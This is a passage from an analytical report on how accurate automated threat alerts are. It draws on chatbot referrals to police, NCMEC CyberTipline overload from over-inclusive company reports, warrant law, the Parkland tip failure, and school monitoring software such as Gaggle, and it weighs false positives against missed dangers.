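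School threat assessment is a closer comparison, because it starts with something a student has said or done rather than a psychiatric history. CNA (2026), a US research organization, describes a study of 166 schools in five states whose staff followed standard guidelines for assessing threats. Someone attempted violence in 234 cases, about 10% of the total, and the attempt succeeded in 177 of those cases. Of these 177 attacks, 102 injured nobody and 7 caused a serious injury. Two smaller studies found attempts in 2.5% and 17% of cases.

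When people who know a student report a threat, there may be about a 1 in 10 chance that violence follows, but only about a 1 in 330 chance that someone gets seriously hurt. The true danger was probably somewhat higher, because staff who take a threat seriously usually do something about it. Reviewers at an AI company have less information, because nobody who knows the user has raised an alarm and the reviewers can't call his teacher. CNA also notes that threats staff classify as substantive (serious) are much more likely to lead to violence than those they classify as transient. Human judgment about threats is therefore somewhat useful, at least when the people judging can ask questions.

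### How often attackers reveal their plans

Many attackers tell someone beforehand, which researchers call leakage, and supporters of more reporting can fairly point to this. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) studied 170 people who carried out mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019 that each killed at least four people. Of these, 79 (46.5%) had told someone that they intended to do harm. Among the 13 who attacked primary and secondary schools, 12 had done so. Earlier studies, most of them smaller, had found leakage in 58% to 87% of cases.

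Only 35 of the 170 attackers had specifically threatened a shooting, while another 44 had talked about violence in more general terms. Most leakage happened in person, and Peterson and colleagues found only 10 attackers who had leaked their plans online. A chatbot company can only detect plans that users type, so software that detects 90% of those plans might still catch only a small fraction of attackers.

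That count of 10 probably understates what happens now, because the data begin decades before the web and end before ChatGPT existed. Lonely people may also tell a chatbot things they would never post publicly. In this study, attackers who had been in counseling or had been suicidal were more likely to leak, which suggests that some wanted help, and people do go to chatbots for help. But Mother Jones found in April 2026 that attackers had used chatbots in planning only a few attacks, which is too few to estimate what share of attackers confide in one.

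Even a correct flag can come too late for police to act. The man who attacked the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh announced his intention online about one minute before he went in, according to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*. Even if a perfect detector had flagged that post, no referral would have arrived in time. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a review of killings by partners, counts a warning sign as "leaking" only if it comes early enough for someone to intervene.

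The bigger problem is that all these studies start with attackers and look backward. They estimate how many attackers make threats, which limits the share of attackers that flagging threats could catch, but a reviewer needs to know how many people who make threats will attack. The two numbers can be very different. Riedman, whose doctoral dissertation tested language models on school threats, estimates that US schools receive about 100,000 threats each year. Even if ten of those threats came from people who went on to shoot someone, 9,999 out of every 10,000 threats would not lead to a shooting. This would be true even if every school shooter made a threat first.

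The same goes for subtler signs. *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* lists isolation, sensitivity to insults, admiration for other attackers and a habit of blaming others, but acknowledges that only a tiny fraction of people with such histories and behavior ever carry out a mass shooting.

### What a conversation adds

A conversation arguably contains much richer evidence than a risk questionnaire. The questionnaire records facts such as a person's age and past offenses, which are true of many people who will never hurt anyone again. A chatbot user may describe his target, weapon and deadline, as the Florida stalker did, and may return to them in later conversations. OpenAI says that messages that seem harmless on their own can suggest something more concerning when they form a pattern within a long conversation or across several.

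This reply is largely right, and it is the main reason to think that referrals can work. Its strength depends on how many harmless people write the same things. Suppose that each week 50 users describe a specific plan to kill a named person and mean it, while another 50 write something equally specific for a novel, as a boast, or to see what the chatbot will do. Half of the people who write such messages are then dangerous, however rare dangerous people are among all users. Almost any sensible threshold would justify referring all 100.

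But if a company stops requiring such details, as OpenAI has, far more harmless people qualify, because millions of people have a grudge and an interest in guns. Reviewers then need other evidence that is just as strong. A long and escalating fixation might be enough, but a few evenings of angry messages would not.

Fiction writers are hard to tell from dangerous users because good fiction is specific. A crime writer needs to know how long a poison takes to work and whether a doctor would notice, and a poisoner would ask the same questions. Reviewers can't just take a user's word that he is writing a novel, since people who want forbidden information say that too. Surrounding material helps, because a user with forty chapters of a detective story is probably a novelist. But reviewers have very little context when someone asks about a single scene in a new chat.

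Venting may be even harder to judge. A woman who tells a chatbot that she could kill her brother for selling their mother's house is angry at a real person but doesn't intend to hurt him, and she has no reason to say so. Some people who write such things don't yet know what they will do. A reviewer then has to predict a decision the user hasn't made, which even careful reading can't reveal.

Recognizing dark humor depends on knowing the speaker. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) ran Google's widely used toxicity detector, Perspective API, on the sarcastic replies of a Chinese chatbot called Robert. It concluded that current detectors mostly respond to aggressive words and lack sensitivity to context and intent. The danger there was that software would miss cruelty expressed without rude words, but the same weakness would also lead it to flag a nurse who jokes about strangling the person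 who writes the shift schedule. Reviewers still can't dismiss everything that sounds like a joke, because people who intend violence sometimes reveal it that way.

Modern language models take context into account far better than a search for aggressive words does, and they keep improving. Unfortunately, published tests provide little evidence of how well the models distinguish dangerous users from harmless ones. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) reports a perfect score at recognizing imminent harm to others, but on ten Reddit posts that the researchers had selected for words such as "kill," "stab" and "shoot," so a simple word search would have found all ten. *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025) gave six models, all now outdated, twelve threats to harm others that therapists had written to be unambiguous. That is a reasonable way to check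 whether a chatbot responds safely in an emergency, but it leaves out people such as novelists and nurses, who may have harmless reasons to mention violence.

The most relevant study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), compared a model's labels with the majority view of human readers on 20 messages from real chat logs. The model found all eight messages in which users expressed violent thoughts, but wrongly labeled two of the other twelve as violent. It did worse at identifying replies in which a chatbot validated a user's violent feelings. Human readers agreed with its label on only three of the ten replies it picked out, even though its instructions excluded video games, fiction, role-play and metaphor.

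Two errors in twelve is a much higher rate than the 1 in 10,000 in the example, but researchers often fill such small samples with difficult cases, so it would be wrong to apply that rate to all users. The human readers also judged whether a message expressed violent thoughts, and nobody checked whether the person who wrote it was dangerous.

Small tests could not establish a low enough error rate even if the models made no mistakes. As a rule of thumb, if software makes no errors on *n* harmless conversations, its actual false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. The Reddit test included 30 posts from other categories, so even with a perfect score, the software could plausibly flag up to 1 in 10 harmless people. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless conversations with no false flags, and these would have to include thrillers, bad jokes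 and family arguments in their usual proportions.

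## What happens to police tip lines when companies send more reports?

Extra reports help the police only if officers can tell which ones matter. If they can't, the useful reports become harder to find, and police may reach fewer victims despite receiving more information. OpenAI's referrals over violence are far too few to overwhelm police, but the CyberTipline has received automated reports on a much larger scale for years.

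### From a company to a detective

Suppose a man uploads an illegal image to a social network, and the company's software recognizes it. The company sends a report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline. A good report contains the image, the man's account details and his IP address, a number that identifies his internet connection. NCMEC's software checks the image against those already in its records, and staff look first at the reports that seem urgent. NCMEC then estimates the man's location and passes the report to one of 61 regional Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, which are networks of state and local police. An officer there reviews the report, gets a subpoena to find out which household was using the IP address and, if the evidence supports it, asks a judge for a warrant to search the home.

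One report that leads police to an abused child is worth a great many that lead nowhere. In *Testimony of Staca Shehan*, Shehan (2026) told senators about a February 2026 report that contained images of the abuse of an infant boy. NCMEC's staff judged that the images were new and used data embedded in the files to find a house in Louisiana where they were probably taken. Within five hours of hearing from NCMEC, state investigators had identified the baby and arrested a suspect.

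NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from companies. NCMEC escalated just over 53,000, or about 1 in 400, because they were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. Staff have to sort through many more reports to find these. Coffren (2025), also testifying for NCMEC, said that its systems alerted staff to more than 1,400 reports a day that seemed to show a child at imminent risk. That is about ten times the number NCMEC escalated per day in 2025, although Coffren's figure seems to be for 2024.

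More than 10% of the companies' reports, or over 2 million, contained too little information for NCMEC to work out where the offense happened. Federal agencies can still see these reports, but NCMEC can't choose a local police force to send them to.

NCMEC also sorts reports by whether they contain enough for police to act on. In 2025, it found that 18.8 million did and classed 4.5 million as "informational," meaning that the company had left out too much or that the image was viral and many people had already reported it. These figures total 23.3 million, 2 million more than NCMEC received. NCMEC says its annual figures count a report once for every jurisdiction it may concern, which probably explains the difference. About a fifth of the combined count is informational, but the share of actual reports could be somewhat different.

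Only about 2 million of the reports concerned the United States. NCMEC traced 1.9 million of those to a particular state, or about 31,000 a year for the average task force.

Just over 300 companies sent reports, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the total. One company's choice of software settings can therefore change the whole system's workload.

### Amazon's million reports

NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 the year before. About 1.1 million of them came from one account, Amazon AI Services. Amazon scanned images and videos from the public web before using them to train its AI models, and reported whatever seemed to match a database of known CSAM.

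Police could do nothing with any of these reports. Amazon did not say where it had found the material, so there was no suspect to trace and no website to ask to remove it. NCMEC said the reports did not include the file or its digital fingerprint, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. In *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Star, the head of the CyberTipline said her team had been "really clear" with Amazon that the reports were unactionable.

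After having people check the files, Amazon (2026) told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that 99.6% of these 1,098,047 reports were wrong and that it had withdrawn them. Only 4,376 concerned real CSAM. Amazon had earlier said that each report matched known CSAM, so the reports had looked true but useless.

A spokesperson had already told Bloomberg that Amazon used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. Even so, the software's error rate was low by ordinary standards. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If it scanned two billion, the software wrongly flagged about 1 in 1,800 of them, and if it scanned more, the error rate was lower. But almost every report was wrong because real CSAM was so rare in the data, as in the earlier chatbot example.

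The 4,376 correct reports were useless, at least until Amazon later gave NCMEC the web addresses it could find. A chatbot company could make the same mistake by reporting a genuine threat without the IP address of the person who made it.

Amazon's false reports accused nobody because they concerned material on the public web rather than its customers' files. A chatbot company that set an equally cautious threshold for reporting conversations would report a person each time.

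The reports misled the public. The CyberTipline's form has a single box marked "Generative AI," and Pfefferkorn explains that companies tick it for several reasons, including AI-made images, prompts that ask for such images, and real photographs found in training data. In July 2025, *The New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of those reports, none of which involved an AI-generated image. A press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim that such material was proliferating. NCMEC learned only in January 2026 that many of Amazon's reports were false, even though Amazon helps to fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board.

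Other AI companies have also sent incomplete reports. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down about 330,000 AI-linked reports besides Amazon's, and 133,000 of them did not specify how AI was involved. NCMEC also lists twelve companies whose reports mostly lacked a usable location. Four are AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

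xAI's case suggests that this problem can be cheap to fix. The company sent more than 135,000 reports in 2025, and over 90% were originally unactionable because they said so little about the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). NCMEC's staff met xAI at its headquarters and then complained to X Corp., after which xAI sent all its past reports again with fuller details. It must have had most of that information all along.

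### Meta's tips in New Mexico

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sent nearly 11 million reports in 2025, more than half of all those NCMEC received. When New Mexico took Meta to trial in 2026 over harm to children, the commander of the state's task force testified that most of the company's reports were "junk tips." The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites his testimony in finding that Meta's reports placed an unusual burden on the police. Another witness said that New Mexico's police lacked the resources to fully investigate all the reports they received.

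These witnesses testified for a state that was suing Meta, but NCMEC had made similar complaints to the Senate. It said Meta had sent duplicate reports and violent material unrelated to children. Police closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because they had too little information to open an investigation, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Some of the weak reports came from software that estimates whether a user who claims to be an adult is a child. If the software is wrong, the company reports a sexual conversation between two adults as a man grooming a girl. Meta (2026) acknowledged in a letter to the committee that it had not explained well enough in its reports why it believed a user was a minor, and that police therefore could not get subpoenas or warrants. Meta has since added a label for cases in which the software flags a user as a possible child but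 nothing in the conversation or profile confirms it.

Meta disputes how much of the problem was its fault. It says it agreed with NCMEC in 2025 to put less serious sexual messages in a new category that would no longer go straight to the task forces, but that a coding error at NCMEC meant they still did. Meta says fixing the error in January 2026 cut the number of non-CSAM reports reaching the task forces by about 45%. If that is right, the police spent months working through reports that both organizations had agreed not to send straight to them.

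Sending fewer reports also has risks. NCMEC criticized Meta for failing on 11 occasions to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts. Meta replied that NCMEC had earlier asked it to escalate only the most urgent cases. Both positions could be fair, since a company that raises its threshold to spare NCMEC's staff will eventually miss a child who needed help.

The court ordered Meta to pay $567 million and change how it treats young users. The main reforms listed in the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) include time limits, age checks and stronger safeguards against sexual blackmail, but none addresses the quality of tips. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that Meta has no deadline for introducing the changes and plans to appeal. The money may pay for more help for young people in New Mexico, but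 the ruling probably won't reduce junk tips much.

### Why police may need a warrant to open a report

The New Mexico commander also testified that his officers need a warrant to view the contents of about 75% of Meta's reports, a higher share than for any other company. They need one because nobody at Meta has viewed those contents.

The Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before searching someone's private files, but it does not restrict private companies. If a Meta employee opens an image and reports it, an officer can usually look at the same image without a warrant, because he is only repeating the company's search. When only software has examined the file, an officer who opens it may be carrying out a new search.

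In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an e-mail, and AOL forwarded the e-mail to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and all four attachments. The federal appeals court that covers New Mexico held that NCMEC was part of the government, or at least its agent, and that opening the e-mail was a search. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four images in a man's e-mail to ones its staff had seen before, but no employee had opened his copies. The appeals court that covers California held that an investigator needed a warrant to look at them. Some other appeals courts have allowed police to open matched files without a warrant, so an officer in Texas may be able to open a file immediately when an officer in California would have to get a warrant first.

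The rule protects people whom software has reported by mistake, because a judge has to consider the evidence before an officer looks through their private pictures. But it makes bad tips take much more time to handle. If a task force receives 1,000 tips in a month, 750 of them need a warrant, and each warrant takes an hour to prepare, the paperwork alone would occupy nearly five full-time officers. Officers may find out only afterward that a file was a joke or a picture of an adult.

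Meta could prevent much of this by having employees look at the files first. It sent more than 2.6 million reports in the last quarter of 2025. Checking each one for a minute would take about 90 full-time reviewers, and five minutes each would take about 450. Meta says it has spent more than $30 billion on safety and security over the past decade, so it can afford them. The work is horrible, and some of those reviewers would suffer. But police officers have to do it now, and the New Mexico commander described burnout among his staff. Employees also make mistakes, as when Google reported a father over photographs he had taken for his son's doctor.

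OpenAI's process for violent threats should mostly avoid the warrant problem, because its employees read a conversation before referring anyone. If a company began sending police whatever its software flagged, officers could have the same problem with text that they have with images.

Reviewers can't help when a company can't see the messages. *Meta's Exploitation Reporting Needs Work, NM Judge Told* (Salvatore, 2026) reports an executive's testimony that encrypted messaging and "ongoing quality issues" had made it harder to give police usable reports.

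### What the law rewards

Meta's main defense in its New Mexico trial was that the federal reporting law was to blame when the company sent too many potentially useless tips. Its head of child safety policy made this argument to the jury, according to Hughes and Dinzeo (2026) in *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*.

The REPORT Act, the 2024 law that widened the reporting duty, also raised the fines for knowingly and willfully failing to report. A company with at least 100 million monthly users can now be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure and $1 million for each later one, up from $150,000 and $300,000. But a company can comply with the law, and avoid these fines, by sending a report that nobody can use. Shehan told senators that the law does not require companies to look for abuse or to send NCMEC timely, substantive or consistent information.

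The law explains why Meta reports doubtful cases, but it doesn't stop Meta from including better information, merging duplicates or having employees look at the files. It is also hard to see how the duty covers violent material with no child in it.

Economists have studied the same incentive in banking. Governments require banks to report customers who may be laundering money, and fine banks that don't. Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) models how a bank responds. In the model, the bank monitors its customers' transactions and judges how suspicious each one is. The government has less information than the bank and relies on its reports to choose whom to investigate. It fines the bank for not reporting a transaction that turns out to be money laundering.

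In a simplified version of the model, the bank decides the same way as the AI company discussed earlier, but faces a fine instead of lawsuits and lost reputation. It reports a transaction if the expected fine for not reporting is more than the cost of filing a report, so a higher fine lowers its threshold for reporting.

Suppose a bank has 100 transactions that each have a 20% chance of being criminal and 900 that each have a 1% chance. Each report costs the bank $50. If the fine for failing to report a criminal transaction is $1,000, the bank reports any transaction with more than a 5% chance of being criminal, so it files 100 reports, and about 20 of them are correct. If the fine rises to $10,000, the threshold falls to 0.5% and the bank reports all 1,000 transactions. It now reports about 29 criminal transactions instead of 20, but only about 2.9% of its reports are correct. The government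 can also no longer tell which 100 the bank found most suspicious, so it learns no more from the reports than if the bank had filed none.

Takáts concluded that larger fines can leave investigators with less information. He argued that evidence from bank reporting was consistent with this, and suggested reducing the fines and charging banks a fee for each report. But with no fine at all, the bank in the model would have no reason to watch its customers or report anyone, so the best fine is somewhere in the middle.

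The model fits the CyberTipline fairly well. Companies' reports of child sex trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023, the year before the REPORT Act, to 105,877 in 2025. Shehan sees the higher figure as a more realistic picture of how many children traffickers sell online, and the law has surely uncovered some real cases. But NCMEC also told the Senate that Meta's reports of trafficking and enticement, nearly 1.2 million in 2025, had "consistency and quality issues" and that police could not pursue many of them. Meta's reports made up roughly four-fifths of the total in those two categories. Unless NCMEC separates the good reports from the bad, it can't treat the increase as a measure of crime while also saying that so much of it is unreliable.

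However, Microsoft, Google, Discord and X all sent fewer reports after the REPORT Act raised fines, according to Axios' *Blackburn presses Big Tech on REPORT Act compliance* (2025). They may have been merging duplicates, missing more abuse or hosting less of it, but the larger fines did not make them report more. A $1 million fine is also tiny for a company of Meta's size unless it fails to report many times, so bad publicity probably matters more.

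The model also assumes that a report contains little beyond the fact that the bank made it. A technology company can tell NCMEC how sure it is, attach the whole conversation and label the most urgent cases. If it does this honestly, it can report doubtful cases without making the serious ones harder to find. Much of the damage from extra reports therefore depends on how well companies, NCMEC and police sort them.

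### How sorting changes the outcome

Suppose a police unit can review 1,000 tips a month and receives exactly that many. Of these, 100 are good, meaning they would lead officers to a child in danger or a serious offender. The unit reviews every tip and finds all 100.

Companies then lower their thresholds, and the number of tips doubles to 2,000. The extra 1,000 include 10 good ones, so there are now 110. If the unit can't tell the good tips from the rest, it reviews a random half and finds 55 good ones on average. The police find 45 fewer good tips than before, even though companies sent them 10 more.

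Police can reverse this by sorting the tips before review, which they call triage. The table shows how many good tips the unit finds if it still reviews 1,000 a month but first tries to pick the most promising.

| Share of the good tips that triage selects for review | Good tips found |
|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 55 |
| 80% | 88 |
| 91% | 100 |
| 100% | 110 |

Triage has to select about 91% of the good tips for the unit to find as many as it did before the increase, and the extra tips help only if it selects more than that. If it selects 80%, which would be a respectable result for most sorting systems, the police find 12 fewer good tips than before.

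Triage also takes time. If a quick look at a tip takes a twentieth as long as a full review, sorting 2,000 tips takes as long as 100 full reviews. Where officers need a warrant to open a file, a quick look may be impossible.

A second team of the same size would let the unit review every report and find all 110 good tips each month, but the payroll would double to add 10 tips to the 100 the first team already finds. Helping those 10 children may well be worth the expense, but the second team might help more children by searching for offenders in other ways.

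If the unit instead takes tips in the order they arrive, the backlog grows by 1,000 a month. After a year, a new tip waits another year before anyone reads it, and a child could spend that time living with an abuser. The REPORT Act requires companies to preserve the contents of their reports for one year, up from 90 days, so some of the evidence could also be disappearing by the time someone reads the tip.

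These figures are hypothetical, and the result depends on the extra tips being hard to distinguish from the original ones. If the extra 1,000 were exact copies, software could merge them in seconds and the unit would lose nothing. Something similar happened at the CyberTipline, where reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly, according to Souras, because Meta began to bundle reports of the same viral image. Police lost no information, because the bundled reports still gave details of every user involved. Many duplicates remain. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique.

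Other reports are much harder to sort. A 2024 Stanford Internet Observatory study of the CyberTipline drew on interviews with people at technology companies, NCMEC and police forces. It found that officers were overwhelmed by the number of reports, but that their deeper problem was working out which to investigate first. An officer might have two reports, each about a person who had uploaded a single image, and be unable to tell from them that one could lead nowhere and the other to someone abusing a child. The study cited estimates that between 5% and 7.6% of US reports led to an arrest. That range doesn't show how many reports were good, because police who lack time will also fail to make arrests on good ones.

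The study attributed the problem to poor reports from companies, slow improvements to NCMEC's technology and legal limits on opening files. Companies and NCMEC have since made progress on the first two. In 2025, NCMEC labeled more than 14.6 million files with details such as the child's apparent age, so its software can recognize the same files later and staff have more time for new ones. Meta now adds more location data and at least 30 messages of conversation to its text-based reports.

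The biggest recent improvements followed pressure from the Senate. Its Judiciary Committee opened an inquiry into eight companies in April 2026, and by August NCMEC was reporting that all eight had "significantly" improved, according to the committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon now has people check material from the web before reporting it. TikTok, which had earlier told NCMEC that it was busy with other priorities, now sends far fewer irrelevant reports. Only 4% of the reports that Grindr, a dating app, sent in 2025 included a location. It has resent about 7,000 of them with better data and promised to do the same for 54,000 more.

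The committee has an interest in saying its inquiry worked, and its summary omits the share of reports that police still can't use. But within months, several of these companies fixed problems that NCMEC had been complaining about for much longer. That suggests they could have sent better reports earlier but had little reason to.

The warrant problem has changed less. Even with better labels, officers can't learn everything about a file without opening it, and appeals courts still disagree about when they can do that without a warrant.

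### The FBI's tip about the Parkland shooter

The closest equivalent to the CyberTipline for threats of violence is the FBI's national tip line. On January 5, 2018, a woman who knew a 19-year-old in Florida called it to warn that he had guns, had talked about killing people and might attack a school. FBI rules required staff to treat the call as a potential threat to life and send it to the Miami field office, but they never did. Less than six weeks later, he killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland.

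This case isn't a very good example of what happens when police have too many tips, though people often cite it as one. The employee who took the call found an earlier tip, from September 2017, about a YouTube comment in which someone with his name had said he would become a professional school shooter. She discussed the case with a supervisor, and they closed it. In the queue example, this would be one of the good tips that the unit did review, and the unit still made the wrong decision.

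Overload could have contributed indirectly. People who close harmless tips all day may come to expect the next one to be harmless, and a supervisor with a long queue has less time to question their decisions. Either effect would be a good reason to worry about chatbot companies sending the FBI thousands more vague reports. But nobody can tell from this one case whether the two employees would have acted differently with fewer tips to review.

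It is also unclear whether agents in Miami would have prevented the attack. The gunman had bought his rifle legally, and Florida had no law letting police ask a court to take guns from someone who seemed dangerous until three weeks after the shooting. Still, a visit from the FBI might have frightened him or led someone to take the guns away, and agents would have had plenty to ask him about. The caller knew him personally and described his weapons, his state of mind and the kind of place he might attack, which is more detail than most reports based on a chatbot conversation will contain.

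## How accurate have automated threat alerts from schools and social media been?

Schools and social networks were scanning people's writing for threats and suicidal thoughts years before ChatGPT was released. Many of the alerts were false or trivial, but the organizations involved have published very little about what happened to the people flagged. The most useful figure comes from Lawrence, Kansas, where school officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be nonissues.

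### What school software scans

Thousands of US school districts use software to monitor what students write on school accounts and devices (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Associated Press). The software covers chats, homework and stored photographs, and can catch text that students type and then delete. Gaggle, one of the main suppliers, serves around 1,500 districts. Its competitors include GoGuardian and Securly (New West Record), and Lightspeed Systems, which sells Lightspeed Alert.

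Suppose a student tells a friend in a late-night chat that she wants to die. Gaggle's software saves a screenshot, and a Gaggle employee reviews it. If the employee thinks it could be serious, Gaggle alerts the school. If the danger seems immediate, Gaggle phones the school and may ask police for a wellness check if nobody answers. Someone at the school then decides whether to talk to the student, call her parents or involve the police. Other products and contracts work differently, and some software can notify school officials and police at the same time.

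School monitoring mostly covers children on accounts that their school provides, whereas chatbot users are mostly adults on their own accounts. An employee looking at a screenshot from a school account also sees less than an OpenAI reviewer, who can read the rest of the conversation. But a school counselor can ask a student what she meant before anyone calls the police, and OpenAI's reviewers have no counselor to send.

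### Alerts in Lawrence and Vancouver

Gaggle alerted the Lawrence district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. More than 200 of these were nonissues that came from homework, according to Lurye's analysis of district records. Gaggle flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health." It also flagged suspected nudity in the work of a photography class and automatically deleted the pictures. Copies on some students' own devices showed that the alarm was false.

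The remaining third, roughly 400 alerts, were not all emergencies, because Gaggle also looks for problems such as bullying. Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If "dozens" means 60, and all of them came in those ten months, about 1 in 20 of all alerts concerned an emergency. That would be excellent if the other 19 led only to a short talk with a teacher. A school board member defended the software in 2024 as a trade "for the greater good." That is a fair description, but the district would need to know both the benefits and the harms to judge the trade. Several current and former students have sued, alleging that the monitoring is unconstitutional.

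These alerts had presumably already passed Gaggle's own reviewers, so most alerts can still be false alarms after a human check. OpenAI's reviewers have more context and may do better. Lawrence later adjusted the software's settings to reduce false alerts, a step that is much easier for a district that records which alerts were wrong. Lurye notes that the companies do not disclose their false-alarm rates, so outsiders see them only when a school has tracked its own.

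In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle's alerts concerned nearly 2,200 students in one year, about 10% of the district's enrollment. Value The Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that the share was about 1 in 4 at the district's arts school, where the principal called in a girl who had written a short story with a mildly violent scene. Chatbots also attract young writers and artists, who give software like Gaggle more to flag but probably aren't more dangerous than other teenagers.

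At a yearly rate of 10%, a student would have about a 52% chance of at least one alert over seven years of middle and high school if each year's alerts were independent of the last. The true figure is probably lower, because the same students are likely to set off alerts repeatedly.

A Vancouver high school counselor defends even the less serious alerts because they give her a reason to meet students she doesn't know. Her argument works when a false alarm leads to a friendly conversation, but not when the same alert goes to the police. In the earlier formula for setting a threshold, the harm of a mistaken report, *C*, is close to zero for a conversation, so the school should follow up even unlikely dangers. As long as *C* is much smaller than *B*, the benefit of a correct report, the threshold rises almost in proportion to *C*. If an arrest does a thousand times as much harm to an innocent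 student as a chat with a counselor, the danger must be about a thousand times as likely to justify alerting the police.

### When police respond to an alert

Police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl in August 2023 over a message on a chat tool linked to her school e-mail. Her friends had been teasing her about her tan by calling her Mexican. When one of them asked what she was planning for Thursday, she replied, "we kill all the Mexico's." The school's monitoring software flagged the message, and she was in custody before noon. Her parents allege in a lawsuit that she was interrogated and strip-searched, and that they could not speak to her until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

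The alert was defensible. Anyone who hadn't seen the teasing would read that sentence as a threat of mass murder, and an adult at the school should have asked her about it. The mistake was bringing in the police before finding out that it was a bad joke. Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring immediate reports to law enforcement of any threat of mass violence against a school, which gives a principal little time to ask questions first. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the message as "a teachable moment." He has an interest in blaming the school, but he is probably right. Still, a company that sells alerts to schools in a state with such a law can predict that some of them will be passed to the police.

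Lightspeed Systems likewise says its software helps schools be "proactive rather than punitive." At a Florida arts school testing Lightspeed Alert, two students typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it. A student journalist who interviewed the teacher told Lurye that "they were taken away like five minutes later." A response that fast might stop an attack, but it leaves almost no time to find out whether the students meant what they wrote.

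The arrest that most resembles a chatbot referral came from a Snapchat post. A teenage girl joked about school shootings in a private story that only chosen friends could see. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours, according to a Florida lawyer who represented her. As with OpenAI's referrals, a technology company went to the authorities about something a user had written outside school systems. No teacher or parent seems to have had a chance to explain the joke first.

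Reporters learn about such cases because families sue or hire lawyers, so the cases can't be used to estimate what share of alerts end in an unjustified arrest. Figures from Polk County, Florida, give a better idea of how often alerts have serious consequences. The district's school safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and these led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, or about one for every seven alerts. The hospitalizations were made under the Baker Act, a state law that lets authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others.

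Polk County has more than 100,000 students, and its safety program received about one alert a year for every 800 students, while Vancouver's alerts concerned 1 student in 10. Differences in student behavior are unlikely to explain so large a gap, so Polk's total probably covers only the more serious alerts, or the district used much stricter settings. Dividing the 72 hospitalizations by every message that Gaggle flagged might therefore give a far lower rate.

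The hospitalizations also don't prove that 72 alerts were right, because the officers who gave the figures to the school board counted how many students went for evaluation, not what the doctors concluded. The count would include both a student whom a doctor sent home the same evening and one who would otherwise have died that night. The evaluation itself can do harm. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that a very large number of children remember it as traumatic.

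### What schools can and can't count

Educators say that the software has saved lives. It probably has, because thousands of districts use it, teenagers write about suicide on school laptops, and some of them must have survived because an adult read the message. But a rescue can look the same as a false alarm, since in both cases an adult talks to a student and nobody dies. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare similar schools with and without the software. The RAND Corporation, a research organization, found in 2023 that no study had comprehensively examined how these programs affect youth suicide prevention.

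The Lawrence figures also leave out students whom the software missed. Officials can count alerts that came to nothing, but to calculate the software's sensitivity they would also need to know how many students in danger didn't set off an alert. A student who plans an attack on his own phone doesn't appear in the data, so the district could respond to every alert and still miss the most dangerous student in the school.

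False alarms can hurt students even if nobody acts on them, because each alert leaves a record, and the screenshot could stay on a server long after a counselor dismisses the alert. When The Associated Press and *The Seattle Times* asked Vancouver's schools what kind of content Gaggle had flagged, the reporters accidentally gained access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. Newsday reports that the files had no password and that anyone with the link could read them. Some contained students' accounts of their suicide attempts.

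### Facebook's calls to emergency services

In November 2017, Facebook announced that it was using software to find posts and live videos that might express thoughts of suicide. Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) reported that this kind of detection had led to more than 100 wellness checks in the previous month. A year later, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had helped emergency workers reach around 3,500 people in twelve months, or nearly 300 a month. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made referrals over violence at about a quarter of that monthly rate.

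Facebook's process for handling posts that suggest a risk of suicide resembles OpenAI's. Advisory Board (2019) reports that either the software or another user flags a post, and an employee then reviews it and can contact local police if the writer seems at imminent risk. Facebook's users, like ChatGPT's, are mostly adults whom the reviewer has never met. But Facebook can also use comments from people who know the writer, which a chatbot conversation doesn't have. CBS News explains that the company treats comments such as "Are you OK?" and "Can I help?" as possible signs of suicidal thoughts.

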